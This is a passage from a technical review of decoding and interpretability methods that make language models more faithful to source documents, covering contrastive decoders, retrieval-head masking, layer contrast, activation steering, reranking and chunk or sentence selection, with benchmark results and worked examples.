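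The top probability falls from 0.80 to 0.50 with the correct World Cup document and from 0.90 to 0.55 with the mistaken one. The rule therefore sets τ to 0.91 and 0.81 respectively, and the memory answer gets the highest probability both times. The table shows the answer each method would give and its probability.

| Decoder | Correct document | Mistaken document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy | Two (0.50) | Three (0.55) |
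| CAD, α = 1 | Three (0.80) | Five (0.96) |
| COIECD | Three (0.80) | Five (0.96) |
| AdaCAD | Two (0.46) | Five (0.56) |
| CoCoA, published formula | Two (0.80) | Three (0.90) |
| CoCoA, published code | Three (0.62) | Five (0.79) |
| NWCAD | Two (0.80) | Three (0.90) |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | Two (0.54) | Three (0.68) |

The true answer is "Three" in both columns, but no decoder gives it in both. Better thresholds would not solve the problem in general. If Argentina really had won five World Cups and every probability in the mistaken-document example stayed the same, the document would be right and the model's memory wrong, but a decoder that uses only the two predictions would still write the same answer. Disagreement between the predictions shows that the sources conflict, and confidence shows how settled each prediction is, but neither shows which source is right.

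Confidence can still be a useful clue if models tend to be more confident when they are right. Jiang and colleagues compared four signals for choosing the direction. The two that compared the confidence of the predictions were more accurate than the two that only measured disagreement. Checking whether the top tokens differed was little better than chance.

Other decoders use information beyond the two predictions. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, trained a small classifier to predict conflict from the model's attention, and applied the contrast only where the classifier found a conflict. On Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 47.2% to 65.3% on NQ-Swap and fell from 88.6% to 88.0% on TriviaQA. Attention may help to locate a conflict, but it doesn't show whether the document itself contains a misprint.

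### TriState-Bench: testing both directions

Most earlier tests of these decoders counted the passage's answer as correct even when it was false, so they could not show whether a method resisted errors in the passage. Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench to measure that separately. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, and asked each model three versions of a question about each fact, without giving it a document. They counted a fact as known if the model got all three right and as unknown if it got all three wrong, and dropped the rest.

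They then paired the facts with accurate or altered passages to create three situations, with 400 questions in each:

- correction, in which memory is wrong and the passage is right;
- resistance, in which memory is right and the passage is wrong;
- agreement, in which both are right.

One altered passage describes John Adams as the first president of the United States. The table shows exact-match scores for ordinary greedy decoding and then for Adaptive Regime Routing.

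| Base model | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 |

When the document was wrong, accuracy rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33%, while it stayed below 4% with CAD, COIECD, AdaCAD and CoCoA. The models still answered at least two in three of these questions incorrectly, although they scored 72% to 94% on the same questions with no passage. Correction fell by two to four points for three of the models.

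Llama 3 8B's improvement on correction probably has little to do with resolving conflicts. A fixed compromise of τ = 0.75 also raised its score there, from 59.5% to 70.5%, even though its memory was wrong about all of these facts. Memory could not have supplied the answers, but it may have helped the model stop after giving them.

The resistance questions in TriState-Bench closely resemble those in NQ-Swap, but the swapped-in answer counts as correct in NQ-Swap and wrong in TriState-Bench. A decoder that improves on one is therefore likely to score worse on the other. A higher resistance score means that the model more often overrides its source, which is a drawback for someone who needs a faithful summary.

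Results on questions with reliable passages were mixed. The method raised Llama 3 8B's exact-match score on Natural Questions from 31.6% to 36.4%, but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's from 60.4% to 48.4%. It also worked less consistently on models trained to follow instructions, which are closer to the models people use. The overall TriState-Bench score rose by about six points for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For Llama 2 13B it fell from 50.2% to 44.2%, because the correction score dropped by 17.8 points while the resistance score rose by only 10.5.

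## Experiments on layers and attention heads, and the decoders built on them

Context-aware decoding (CAD) and its variants compare a model's predictions with and without the source document, without using information about how the model produced them. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the parts that carry information from the document into the output. They can then disable or strengthen those parts and see whether the output becomes more or less faithful.

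### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A Transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. For every position in the text, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, including those of the document, and a feed-forward network, which uses only the information already at the current position. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward networks hold much of the model's memory. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

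After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits. Researchers can apply the same conversion after an earlier layer to see what the model would have predicted at that point. They call this the logit lens.

### Masking retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for attention heads that copy from the prompt. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. A head counts as copying a token if the model writes that token while the head attends most strongly to the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies. For example, if the sentence is "The exhibition will run for four weeks" and each word is one token, a head that copies five of the seven tokens scores 5/7,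 or 0.71.

The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called any head that averaged above 0.1 a retrieval head. Between 3% and 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% never copied anything. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses this score.

They then masked the retrieval heads, which removes their contribution to the residual stream. With the top 50 masked, every model scored below 50% on new hidden sentences, while masking random heads did much less damage. One hidden sentence gave eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. With some of the retrieval heads masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, its answer was the Golden Gate Bridge.

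Retrieval heads are chosen for copying, so masking them is bound to hurt performance on a copying test. Wu and colleagues therefore also asked Mistral 7B questions about recent news articles, which it could not answer from memory. Masking retrieval heads lowered F1 by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference.

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) ran a broader version of the experiment on Llama 3 8B. The summary column gives FactKB scores, and the other columns give the percentage of responses that contained the expected answer. The model was given no document with the quiz questions.

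| Heads masked | XSum summaries | NQ-Swap, altered passages | Ordinary passages | Quiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 56.6 |
| 10 retrieval heads | 36.6 | 42.9 | 64.3 | 55.8 |
| 10 random heads | 44.5 | 61.4 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| 100 retrieval heads | 17.1 | 39.0 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| 100 random heads | 28.5 | 54.7 | 66.5 | 47.0 |

Masking ten retrieval heads, about 1% of the total, lowered scores by 18 points on altered passages but by less than one point on questions answered from memory. Masking 100 retrieval heads harmed answers from documents more than masking 100 random heads did, but harmed answers from memory less. This is strong evidence that retrieval heads carry text from the source into the output. ROUGE-L did not reflect the damage to the summaries, rising from 19.9 to 20.5 when ten retrieval heads were masked.

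The experiment shows that the model needs these heads, but not that ordinary hallucinations happen because the heads fail. The only evidence on that question comes from observing unmasked models. When such a model invented an answer, Wu and colleagues found that its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carries little meaning. When it gave a wrong answer taken from the text, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part.

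### Predicting errors and causing them

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied ordinary errors, using the human labels in RAGTruth and responses from Llama 2 7B. They computed two scores:

- The external context score measures a head's use of the document. It takes the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most and compares their average final-layer state with the state of the token being written.
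- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction. It is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the logit-lens predictions before and after the network.

In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the external context score was higher for faithful responses than for hallucinated ones. The parametric knowledge score was higher for hallucinated responses, especially in the later layers. A detector that combined the two reached an AUC of 0.75 on RAGTruth, against 0.73 for the best of the other methods. AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated response as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so guessing gives 0.5. (Lookback Lens, another detector, uses the ratio of attention on the source to attention on the new text.)

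These scores predict errors, but a low external context score may describe an unfaithful response without causing it. A response that repeats what the document says will resemble the document in the model's internal states, whichever head one examines. This could explain why nearly every head showed the difference.

Sun and colleagues also added noise to the attention of the heads that tend to copy and amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes lowered the probability of faithful responses more than the same changes did elsewhere in the model. This supports the view that these components play a causal role in hallucination but does not prove it, because a model that gives one faithful response a lower probability might write another faithful response instead of a hallucination.

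Their fix, AARF, makes the opposite changes during decoding. When the detector's score for a token passes a threshold, AARF multiplies the output of the copying heads by a number above 1 and the output of the later feed-forward networks by a number below 1. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results showed some improvement over ordinary responses. No human labellers checked its judgements, and model judges make errors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

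### Correct attention, wrong summary

Sun and colleagues concluded that the model more often lost information that its heads had retrieved than failed to attend to it. A June 2026 study by Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, points to the same conclusion. It measured how concentrated the model's attention was over the source text using optimal transport. If attention is pictured as a pile of earth, optimal transport gives the least work needed to reshape it into another pile, such as an even layer.

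The measure worked well on German-to-English translations unrelated to their source, with an AUC of 0.94. In these translations, attention stayed on a few positions from the first word onward. The AUC fell to 0.63 for translations that were largely but not completely detached from the source, and to 0.57 for those that repeated themselves.

On summaries, the detection method was only slightly better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy was 57.2% on CNN/Daily Mail and 57.6% on XSum, compared with 69.9% and 74.3% for MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents. The method's scores are also too high, because the researchers chose its detection threshold using the same summaries they tested it on.

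Onyshchuk and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of error. A translation model that produces a detached hallucination ignores its source, whereas a summarisation model can attend to the right words and still misstate them. For example, a model that wrongly writes that the museum's exhibition runs for "twelve weeks" has to find the 12 in the document, so its attention may look normal. The test itself may also have contributed. The researchers averaged the attention of all heads, which could hide a few important ones. They also took the attention from T5 models, while the test set collects summaries from many systems, so T5 was mostly processing text that other systems had generated.

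### How DeCoRe works

DeCoRe, the decoder that Gema and colleagues built, uses the masking experiment to make a deliberately bad prediction and then moves away from it. For each token it takes four steps:

1. Run the model normally to get p_normal.
2. Run it again on the same prompt with the top retrieval heads masked to get p_masked.
3. Calculate the entropy of the normal prediction, −Σ p_normal ln p_normal, and use it as the contrast strength α. The less certain the model is, the stronger the contrast.
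4. Combine the two predictions: p_DeCoRe ∝ p_normal^(1+α) / p_masked^α.

DeCoRe's last step uses CAD's formula, with the masked prediction replacing the prediction made without the document. The document stays in the prompt for both predictions, so DeCoRe also works on tasks that have no separate document to remove.

In principle, this lets it correct some misreadings that CAD cannot. In the example, the model confuses the exhibition's length with the age limit and gives "twelve" a probability of 0.665, and its prediction has an entropy of 0.83. The table shows two hypothetical versions of the masked prediction.

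| | "four" | "twelve" | "ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prediction | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Masked, case A | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| DeCoRe, case A | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Masked, case B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DeCoRe, case B | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

In case A, the retrieval heads were supplying the correct "four", so masking them makes "four" less likely in the comparison prediction, and the contrast restores it. In case B, the same heads had copied the wrong number. Masking them removes the error from the comparison prediction, so the contrast makes the error more likely. Wu and colleagues saw errors like the one in case B, where active retrieval heads attended to the wrong part of the text.

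### Results for summaries and reading

Gema and colleagues tested DeCoRe on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the four models.

| Decoder | XSum, FactKB | XSum, ROUGE-L | Ordinary passages | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.8 | 19.7 | 69.1 | 68.7 |
| CAD | 68.7 | 18.0 | 69.1 | 78.3 |
| DeCoRe | 69.8 | 18.4 | 70.6 | 72.4 |

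DeCoRe did about as well as CAD on summaries but gained less than half as much on altered passages. It did better than CAD on ordinary passages, where it improved all four models by 1.0 to 1.8 points. On questions that need several facts from the supplied text, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy with written reasoning from 69.8% to 74.5%, while the 70B model gained only half a point.

Retrieval heads account for less of the summarisation gain than the method's name suggests. Masking 70 random heads instead still raised Llama 3 8B's FactKB score from 47.6 to 60.2 on average, compared with 66.1 for the best choice of retrieval heads. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from contrasting the model with a damaged copy of itself, whichever heads were masked. The choice of heads mattered more on NQ-Swap, where masking retrieval heads gained 5.5 points and the best random setting gained 1.6.

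The published scores also make DeCoRe look somewhat better than it is. For Llama 3 8B, the main results match the best scores from a sweep of 10 to 100 masked heads. The best number was 90 for summaries and 10 for both reading tests, and someone using DeCoRe on a new task would have to find it first. Setting the contrast strength by entropy added at most about two points over a fixed strength on Llama 3 8B, and on Qwen2 7B a fixed strength did slightly better on NQ-Swap.

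### HICD: spreading attention evenly

*HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) weakens the model differently. It measures how sensitive the model's loss is to each head, using examples with right and wrong answers, and picks the heads that matter most for the task. It then makes each chosen head attend equally to every position so far, so at the hundredth token each position gets 1% of the attention, however irrelevant it is. Finally, it contrasts the weakened model's prediction with the normal one, as DeCoRe does.

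Spreading attention usually worked better than masking the same heads. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the next sentence, LLaMA 7B scored 84.2% with spread attention, 80.4% with masked heads and 77.6% with ordinary decoding.

With source documents, however, HICD barely improved on CAD. Averaged over three models, HICD raised FactKB scores on XSum from 47.7 to 63.6, compared with 63.5 for CAD. On NQ-Swap, it raised accuracy from 58.8% to 72.0%, compared with 71.3% for CAD. CAD needs no labelled examples, but choosing HICD's heads for XSum required false summaries written by GPT-4.

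### Contrasting layers: DoLa and SLED

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, compare predictions from two depths of the same model. At each token, DoLa reads predictions from a set of earlier layers through the logit lens and picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. It scores each token by

ln p_final − ln p_early

and applies the usual plausibility limit of one tenth. The idea is that facts emerge late. For the capital of Washington state, "Seattle" had a similar probability at every depth, while the correct "Olympia" gained probability in the higher layers. The contrast therefore favours "Olympia". The method is cheap, adding 1% to 8% to the time per token.

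SLED also compares layers but changes the logits more gradually. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) explains that SLED uses the differences between the final and earlier logits to estimate the knowledge stored in the model but not fully reflected in its output. It then moves the final logits towards that estimate, with a step like those used in training. Two settings control how many of the top tokens SLED considers and how far it moves the logits.

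Neither method separates the source document from the model's memory, because the document is in the prompt at every layer. A token can gain probability late because an attention head copied it from the document or because a feed-forward network supplied it from memory. For example, if the museum document gives 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower was finished, a late rise in probability could favour either 1899, copied from the document, or the correct year, 1889, recalled from memory.

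| | 1899 (document) | 1889 (memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Final layer | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Ratio | 1.25 | 4 |

Ordinary greedy decoding writes 1899, which is faithful to the document. DoLa writes 1889, the date from the model's memory, because that date emerged in later layers. If the document's date had emerged later, DoLa would have favoured it instead. DoLa's preference for late-emerging memory is a real concern because *ReDeEP* associates hallucinations with what the later feed-forward networks add. AARF tries to reduce these late additions, which DoLa amplifies.

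Chuang and colleagues designed DoLa to draw out knowledge stored in the model and did not test it on summaries. Gema and colleagues tested it on summaries and found little effect on either Llama 3 model or on Mistral 7B. On Qwen2 7B, contrasting with the later half of the layers lowered the FactKB score from 68.7 to 55.7.

Layer contrast also cannot supply a fact that the model fails to recall. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) gives an example about Josh Blue, a comedian with a disability. With both greedy decoding and SLED, the model correctly said that the Paralympics are for athletes with disabilities, but wrongly concluded that Blue could not take part.

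### Truthful answers and informative answers

DoLa's best-known results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The answer "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative, so the main score includes only answers that are both truthful and informative. For LLaMA 33B, DoLa raised that score from 31.7% to 49.1%, while truthfulness alone fell from 62.5% to 56.4%.

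Subtracting one score from the other shows what happened. The table includes contrastive decoding against the smaller LLaMA 7B.

| Decoder | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.7 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Contrast with LLaMA 7B | 36.7 | 44.8 | 18.5 |
| DoLa | 49.1 | 7.3 | 43.6 |

With DoLa, the model stopped giving non-answers and produced both more good answers and more false ones. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it had replied "I have no comment", but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide. The share of informative answers that were true rose from 46% to 53%, though the two figures cover different sets of questions. Overall truthfulness rose for the other three LLaMA sizes.

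DeCoRe produced the opposite pattern on Llama 3 70B. Truthfulness rose slightly, from 88.7% to 89.2%, but the joint score fell from 66.5% to 49.1%. Ranking the decoders by only one of these scores would give the wrong order for some purposes.

### Activation steering

Steering changes the model's internal states directly, without computing a second prediction. In the simplest version, researchers record the states for two kinds of output, such as true and false answers, and add the difference between them to the residual stream or to selected attention heads as the model generates text.

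A direction that separates two kinds of output may do nothing useful when added to a model's activations. Huang recommends comparing it with random directions of the same size, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The review describes studies in which one direction predicts whether the model will follow its memory or the document, and others in which changing the activations along a direction switches the answer. As with contrastive decoding, these results don't show which source is right.

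Gema and colleagues ran one of the few tests of steering on source documents. They used Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which trains classifiers on TruthfulQA to find attention heads associated with true answers, then shifts those heads' outputs. The table shows scores for Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Ordinary | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| XSum, FactKB | 47.6 | 34.4 |
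| Ordinary passages | 69.7 | 56.2 |
| NQ-Swap | 60.6 | 51.1 |

ITI improved the model's performance on the task it was trained on but made the model less faithful on all three document tests. On the 70B model, it had little effect on faithfulness and lowered the TruthfulQA score. Steering can also harm ordinary language ability. In the original ITI experiment on LLaMA 7B, the log loss on web text rose from 2.16 to 2.41, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 22%.

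The field is growing fast, with 29 of the 48 studies of internal states in Huang's review dating from 2026. Several newer methods try to limit side effects. ORBIT rotates the state by an amount that depends on the token, and SKOP avoids changes that are likely to disturb attention. SPACE trains probes for truthfulness and faithfulness together. These methods need the same document tests as ITI, because protecting a chosen quantity inside the model does not guarantee that the model can still read or summarise well after the edit.

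A change at the last position of the prompt directly affects the first word of the output. It affects later words only if it alters stored information that the model uses later. A change that corrects a one-word answer may therefore fade over the length of a summary.

### Access, tuning and transfer

Every method here requires access to the model's internal states, which rules out services that return only text. Most also need to be retuned for different models or tasks. DoLa, for example, worked best with later layers on TruthfulQA and earlier ones on reasoning tests. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* reports searching over two SLED settings for each model, after its researchers asked SLED's developers for help reproducing the method.

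Using attention heads chosen for one task can lower a model's score on another. LLaMA 7B scored 22.5 on a test of recognising hallucinated summaries. HICD raised the score to 35.2 with heads chosen for that test, but lowered it to 20.6 with heads chosen for HellaSwag.

Models in the same family tend to have similar retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of a base model and its later versions, including chat models and one with a mixture-of-experts design. Between families the correlation was below 0.1, so each new family needs its own search. The trials of DeCoRe and HICD used models from 2024 or earlier, all built from ordinary attention layers. It is unclear whether a small set of heads would still do most of the copying in a model that replaces many of those layers with another mechanism.

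## Trials of decoders that score text against the source

Contrastive decoders change next-token probabilities without checking whether the resulting statement agrees with the document. Other decoders generate candidate texts, score them against the document and keep the best. How much text they score at a time determines how late they can undo a mistake.

| Method | Unit | Basis of the score | Point at which a mistake becomes final |
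|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting | Next token | Whether the token occurs in the document | When the decoder writes the token |
| Lookahead | Next token | Faithfulness of the summary that would follow | When the decoder writes the token, unless a beam search keeps another version |
| Chunk selection | About eight tokens | Attention to the document | When the decoder adds the chunk |
| Sentence selection | Sentence | A fact-checking model | When the decoder assembles the summary |
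| Reranking | Whole summary | Several faithfulness scores | When the decoder picks a summary |

### Beam search and reranking

Beam search keeps several partial texts, while greedy decoding keeps only one. At each step, beam search extends every text with its likely next tokens and keeps the most probable results. It can therefore drop an early choice if texts that made a different choice become more probable.

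Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, tested beam search with BART. They also reranked the ten candidate summaries from beam search by faithfulness instead of probability, using four automatic scores with weights fitted to human labels, and tried lookahead, described below. Three crowd workers rated each of 200 summaries per dataset and method. The table gives the percentage of summaries that a majority of the workers found free of factual errors.

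| Decoder | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p sampling | 32.0 | 81.5 |
| Greedy | 45.0 | 92.5 |
| Beam search | 43.5 | 98.0 |
| Beam search with reranking | 49.5 | 98.5 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5 | 98.5 |

On XSum, reranking raised the number of faithful summaries from 87 to 99 out of 200, though the difference could be partly due to chance. On CNN/Daily Mail, it produced only one more faithful summary, because nearly all the summaries from beam search were already faithful.

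The XSum figure for sampling is doubtful because BART's automatic scores were almost the same whether the top-p total was 0.1 or 0.9, although 0.1 should give nearly the same text as greedy decoding. The error rate of PEGASUS, another summariser, rose as expected over that range, from 68% to 76% according to DAE, a model that checks each grammatical relation in a summary against the document. Sampling therefore does seem to make summaries less faithful.

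Wan and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which reranking with the best of several entailment models increased the number of unfaithful summaries by 3%.

### The ceiling on reranking

A reranker can only choose from the candidates it has. Suppose a model writes four summaries, each faithful with probability 0.3, independently of the others. All four are unfaithful with probability 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, so even a perfect scorer could only raise the share of faithful summaries from 30% to 76%.

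In practice, errors are correlated because the same model processes the same document each time. Suppose half of all documents are easy and each summary of them is faithful with probability 0.6, while every summary of the other half is unfaithful. The average probability is still 0.3, but at least one of the four summaries is faithful in only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) = 49% of cases. If all four were always right or wrong together, the figure would be 30%, and reranking would not help. Candidates from a single beam search are especially likely to share errors, since they often differ by only a few words.

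An imperfect scorer lowers the result further. Suppose it accepts 90% of faithful summaries and 30% of unfaithful ones, and the decoder picks at random from those it accepts, or from all four if it accepts none. The share of accepted summaries that are faithful is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 = 56%

With four independent candidates, the decoder picks a faithful summary 53% of the time. Adding more candidates could not raise this above 56%, no matter how many of them were faithful.

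As Wan and colleagues widened the beam, the highest faithfulness score among the candidates kept rising, while the most probable candidate's score barely changed. They concluded that a wider search finds more faithful summaries. This is plausible, but the highest of many noisy scores would also rise with more candidates, even if their true quality stayed the same.

### Looking ahead before choosing a token

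Lookahead applies the faithfulness score while the model is still writing. For each of the five most probable next tokens, the decoder completes the summary greedily, scores the result, and adds that score to the usual one:

ln P(text including the token | document) + w × h(completed summary, document)

Here h is the faithfulness score and w is its weight, which was 25 for CNN/Daily Mail and 55 for XSum. In the museum example, the model gives "twelve" a probability of 0.665 and "four" a probability of 0.245 as the length of the exhibition in weeks, a difference of 1.0 in log probability. At w = 25, the decoder chooses "four" if the summary that follows from it has a faithfulness score more than 0.04 higher than the one that follows from "twelve", on a scale from 0 to 1.

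Wan and colleagues used a form of BERTScore that matches each word of the summary to the most similar word in the document. The museum document contains the number 12, so "twelve weeks" might score almost as well as "four weeks". This kind of score is better suited to detecting extrinsic additions than swapped details.

Even so, lookahead gave the best human ratings on XSum. Raters also found its summaries the most informative on both datasets, so it did not gain faithfulness by saying less. However, its summaries copied somewhat more from the articles, and a measure of rewording fell by 7%.

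On CNN/Daily Mail, scoring only the text written so far left greedy decoding's DAE error rate at about 8.2%, while completing the summary before scoring it cut the rate to 5.7%. Generating these completions makes lookahead slow, so the researchers also trained a new model on the summaries it produced. With greedy decoding, that model kept just over half of lookahead's reduction in DAE errors on XSum.

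### Choosing among short chunks

Scoring smaller units can raise the maximum success rate. Suppose a summary consists of five chunks, each faithful with independent probability 0.786, so that the whole summary is faithful 30% of the time. Choosing the best of four whole summaries yields a faithful one at most 76% of the time. If the decoder instead samples four versions of each chunk and a perfect scorer picks one before the next chunk begins, the success rate is (1 − 0.214⁴)⁵, or 99%. The decoder generates the same amount of text in both cases. However, fragments are harder to judge, as the lookahead results showed.

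Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, avoided the need to interpret a fragment by scoring the model's attention instead. For each attention head, they calculated a lookback ratio:

lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_new)

A_source is a head's average attention to each token of the source text, and A_new is its average attention to each token the model has generated. Suppose a head gives 70% of its attention to a document of 100 tokens and 30% to the ten tokens written so far. The averages are 0.007 and 0.03, so the ratio, 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.03), is only 0.19, even though most of the attention goes to the document.

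For Llama 2 7B, this gives 1,024 ratios per token. The researchers averaged them over a span and trained a logistic classifier to predict whether the span was faithful. For decoding, they trained it on 1,000 GPT-4o-labelled summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. The classifier can't choose between individual tokens, because every possible next token comes from the same attention pattern. The decoder therefore samples eight chunks of eight tokens, adds the chunk with the highest predicted faithfulness to the text, and repeats.

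| Scorer guiding Llama 2 7B | XSum, judged faithful | Natural Questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Lookback ratios | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Entailment model, same training examples | 44.1 | 72.5 |
| Entailment model, 731,000 training examples | 59.0 | 74.2 |

The attention classifier matched an entailment model trained on about 700 times as much data. Decoding with the smaller entailment model produced worse XSum summaries than greedy decoding, so sampling several chunks is not enough without a good scorer. The classifier's XSum result may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-4o both labelled the training examples and judged the final summaries. The bias is probably modest, since people agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's verdicts in a small check.

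Faithful text was associated with more attention to the document in some heads and more attention to the model's own output in others. The classifier needed both kinds of head to work well. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second kind helps keep the text consistent with itself.

The method can't help if all eight chunks are wrong, and it never revisits a chunk it has added. The ratios came from a 2023 model, but *LEMON* (2026), which deals with monitoring new models for misbehaviour, still describes them as features for detecting unsupported text.

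### Choosing sentences

Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, sampled five versions of each sentence and kept the one whose words appeared most often in the others. The model then continued from that sentence. The idea is that supported details recur across samples more often than invented ones.

The score does not use the source document, so it fails when samples share an error. If three of five samples wrongly say that the exhibition will run for twelve weeks, "twelve" gets more support than "four". Huang argues more generally that agreement between samples from one model provides no independent evidence.

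With Llama 2 13B on CNN/Daily Mail, human raters found 74.7% of sentences from Malon and Zhu's decoder free of errors, compared with 69.0% for beam search. On XSum the two were nearly level, at 74.1% and 73.9%. The decoder had a large advantage on both datasets when measured by an entailment-based score. That score fell sharply when the researchers generated five complete summaries and then picked sentences from them. Malon and Zhu concluded that later sentences need to follow from the ones the decoder has already chosen.

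A newer method does pick sentences from finished summaries, but checks them against the source. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, generated 12 summaries per article, split them into sentences, and selected a fixed number of sentences for the final summary. Each sentence i has a utility uᵢ, which combines its coverage of the article with its factuality according to MiniCheck. Each pair has a redundancy Rᵢⱼ, which measures how much the two sentences repeat each other. In its general form, the method looks for the set with the highest value of

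Σ uᵢ − α Σ Rᵢⱼ

where the second sum runs over the pairs of selected sentences. Suppose the budget for the museum summary is two sentences and α is 0.5.

| Pair of sentences | Utilities | Redundancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum will open the exhibition on 3 March. The exhibition opens on 3 March. | 0.90 + 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| The museum will open the exhibition on 3 March. It will run for twelve weeks. | 0.90 + 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
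| The museum will open the exhibition on 3 March. Children under 12 enter free. | 0.90 + 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.45 |

The rule selects the third pair because the first repeats itself and the second contains an error that lowers its utility. The main experiments used a related rule that also favours varied, high-utility sentences.

Annotators compared 100 of the resulting summaries with ordinary ones and preferred the new version in 61 cases and the ordinary one in 26. Only one annotator judged each pair, so the study couldn't measure agreement between annotators. Ratings for coherence were slightly lower, perhaps because a sentence taken from one summary may not follow from a sentence taken from another. For example, if the sentence that introduces a person is missing, a later "he" has nothing to refer to.

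### Text that pleases the scorer

A decoder that keeps the highest-scoring text favours faithful candidates, but also candidates that the scorer overrates, and a more extensive search finds more of these overrated candidates. A higher score on the measure used for selection is therefore weak evidence that the text is more faithful.

Wan and colleagues reranked the same XSum candidates using one score at a time. FactCC is a classifier trained to recognise summaries that agree with their source, and QuestEval compares answers to questions about the summary and the source. A lower DAE error rate is better.

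| Score used for reranking | FactCC | DAE error rate | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 63.5 | 37.1 |
| FactCC | 41.9 | 63.5 | 37.0 |
| DAE | 23.3 | 50.8 | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 23.1 | 60.4 | 41.2 |
| Combined score | 40.1 | 51.5 | 40.1 |

Choosing by FactCC nearly doubled the FactCC score and left the other two scores unchanged. Choosing by the combined score improved all three, but the combined score includes all three as components. The human ratings are better evidence of a real gain, and they rose much less than the FactCC score.

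The sentence selector has the same weakness, because Wang and colleagues used MiniCheck both to choose sentences and to evaluate the results. With Llama 3.1 8B on CNN/Daily Mail, the MiniCheck score rose by 11.6 points, while FactCC and AlignScore, which played no part in the selection, rose by less than five. FactKB and another score, FaithLens, did not change significantly, but both were already near 99 and had little room to rise. On Multi-News, a dataset of summaries that each cover several articles, FaithLens rose from 68.5 to 95.1. Selection therefore seems to improve more than the MiniCheck score, at least when there are several articles to summarise.

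Llama's ROUGE-2 score on CNN/Daily Mail also fell, from 14.8 to 5.2. Some loss is normal when a model stops imitating the reference summaries, but a fall this large suggests that the selected sentences covered different points.

### Adding weight to words from the document

*Context-Fidelity Boosting* works on single tokens and adds a number, the boost, to the logit of every token that occurs in the source document. It borrows the idea from watermarking, which makes a secret set of tokens slightly more likely so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. The method has three levels:

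- Static boosting adds the same amount δ to every token from the document.
- Context-aware boosting sets the amount between a minimum and a maximum: δ(D) = δ_min + (δ_max − δ_min) × D. Here D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same measure of disagreement that AdaCAD uses.
- Token-aware boosting gives more of δ(D) to tokens that seem relevant. Relevance is 60% attention to the token in the document and 40% similarity in meaning to the document's words.

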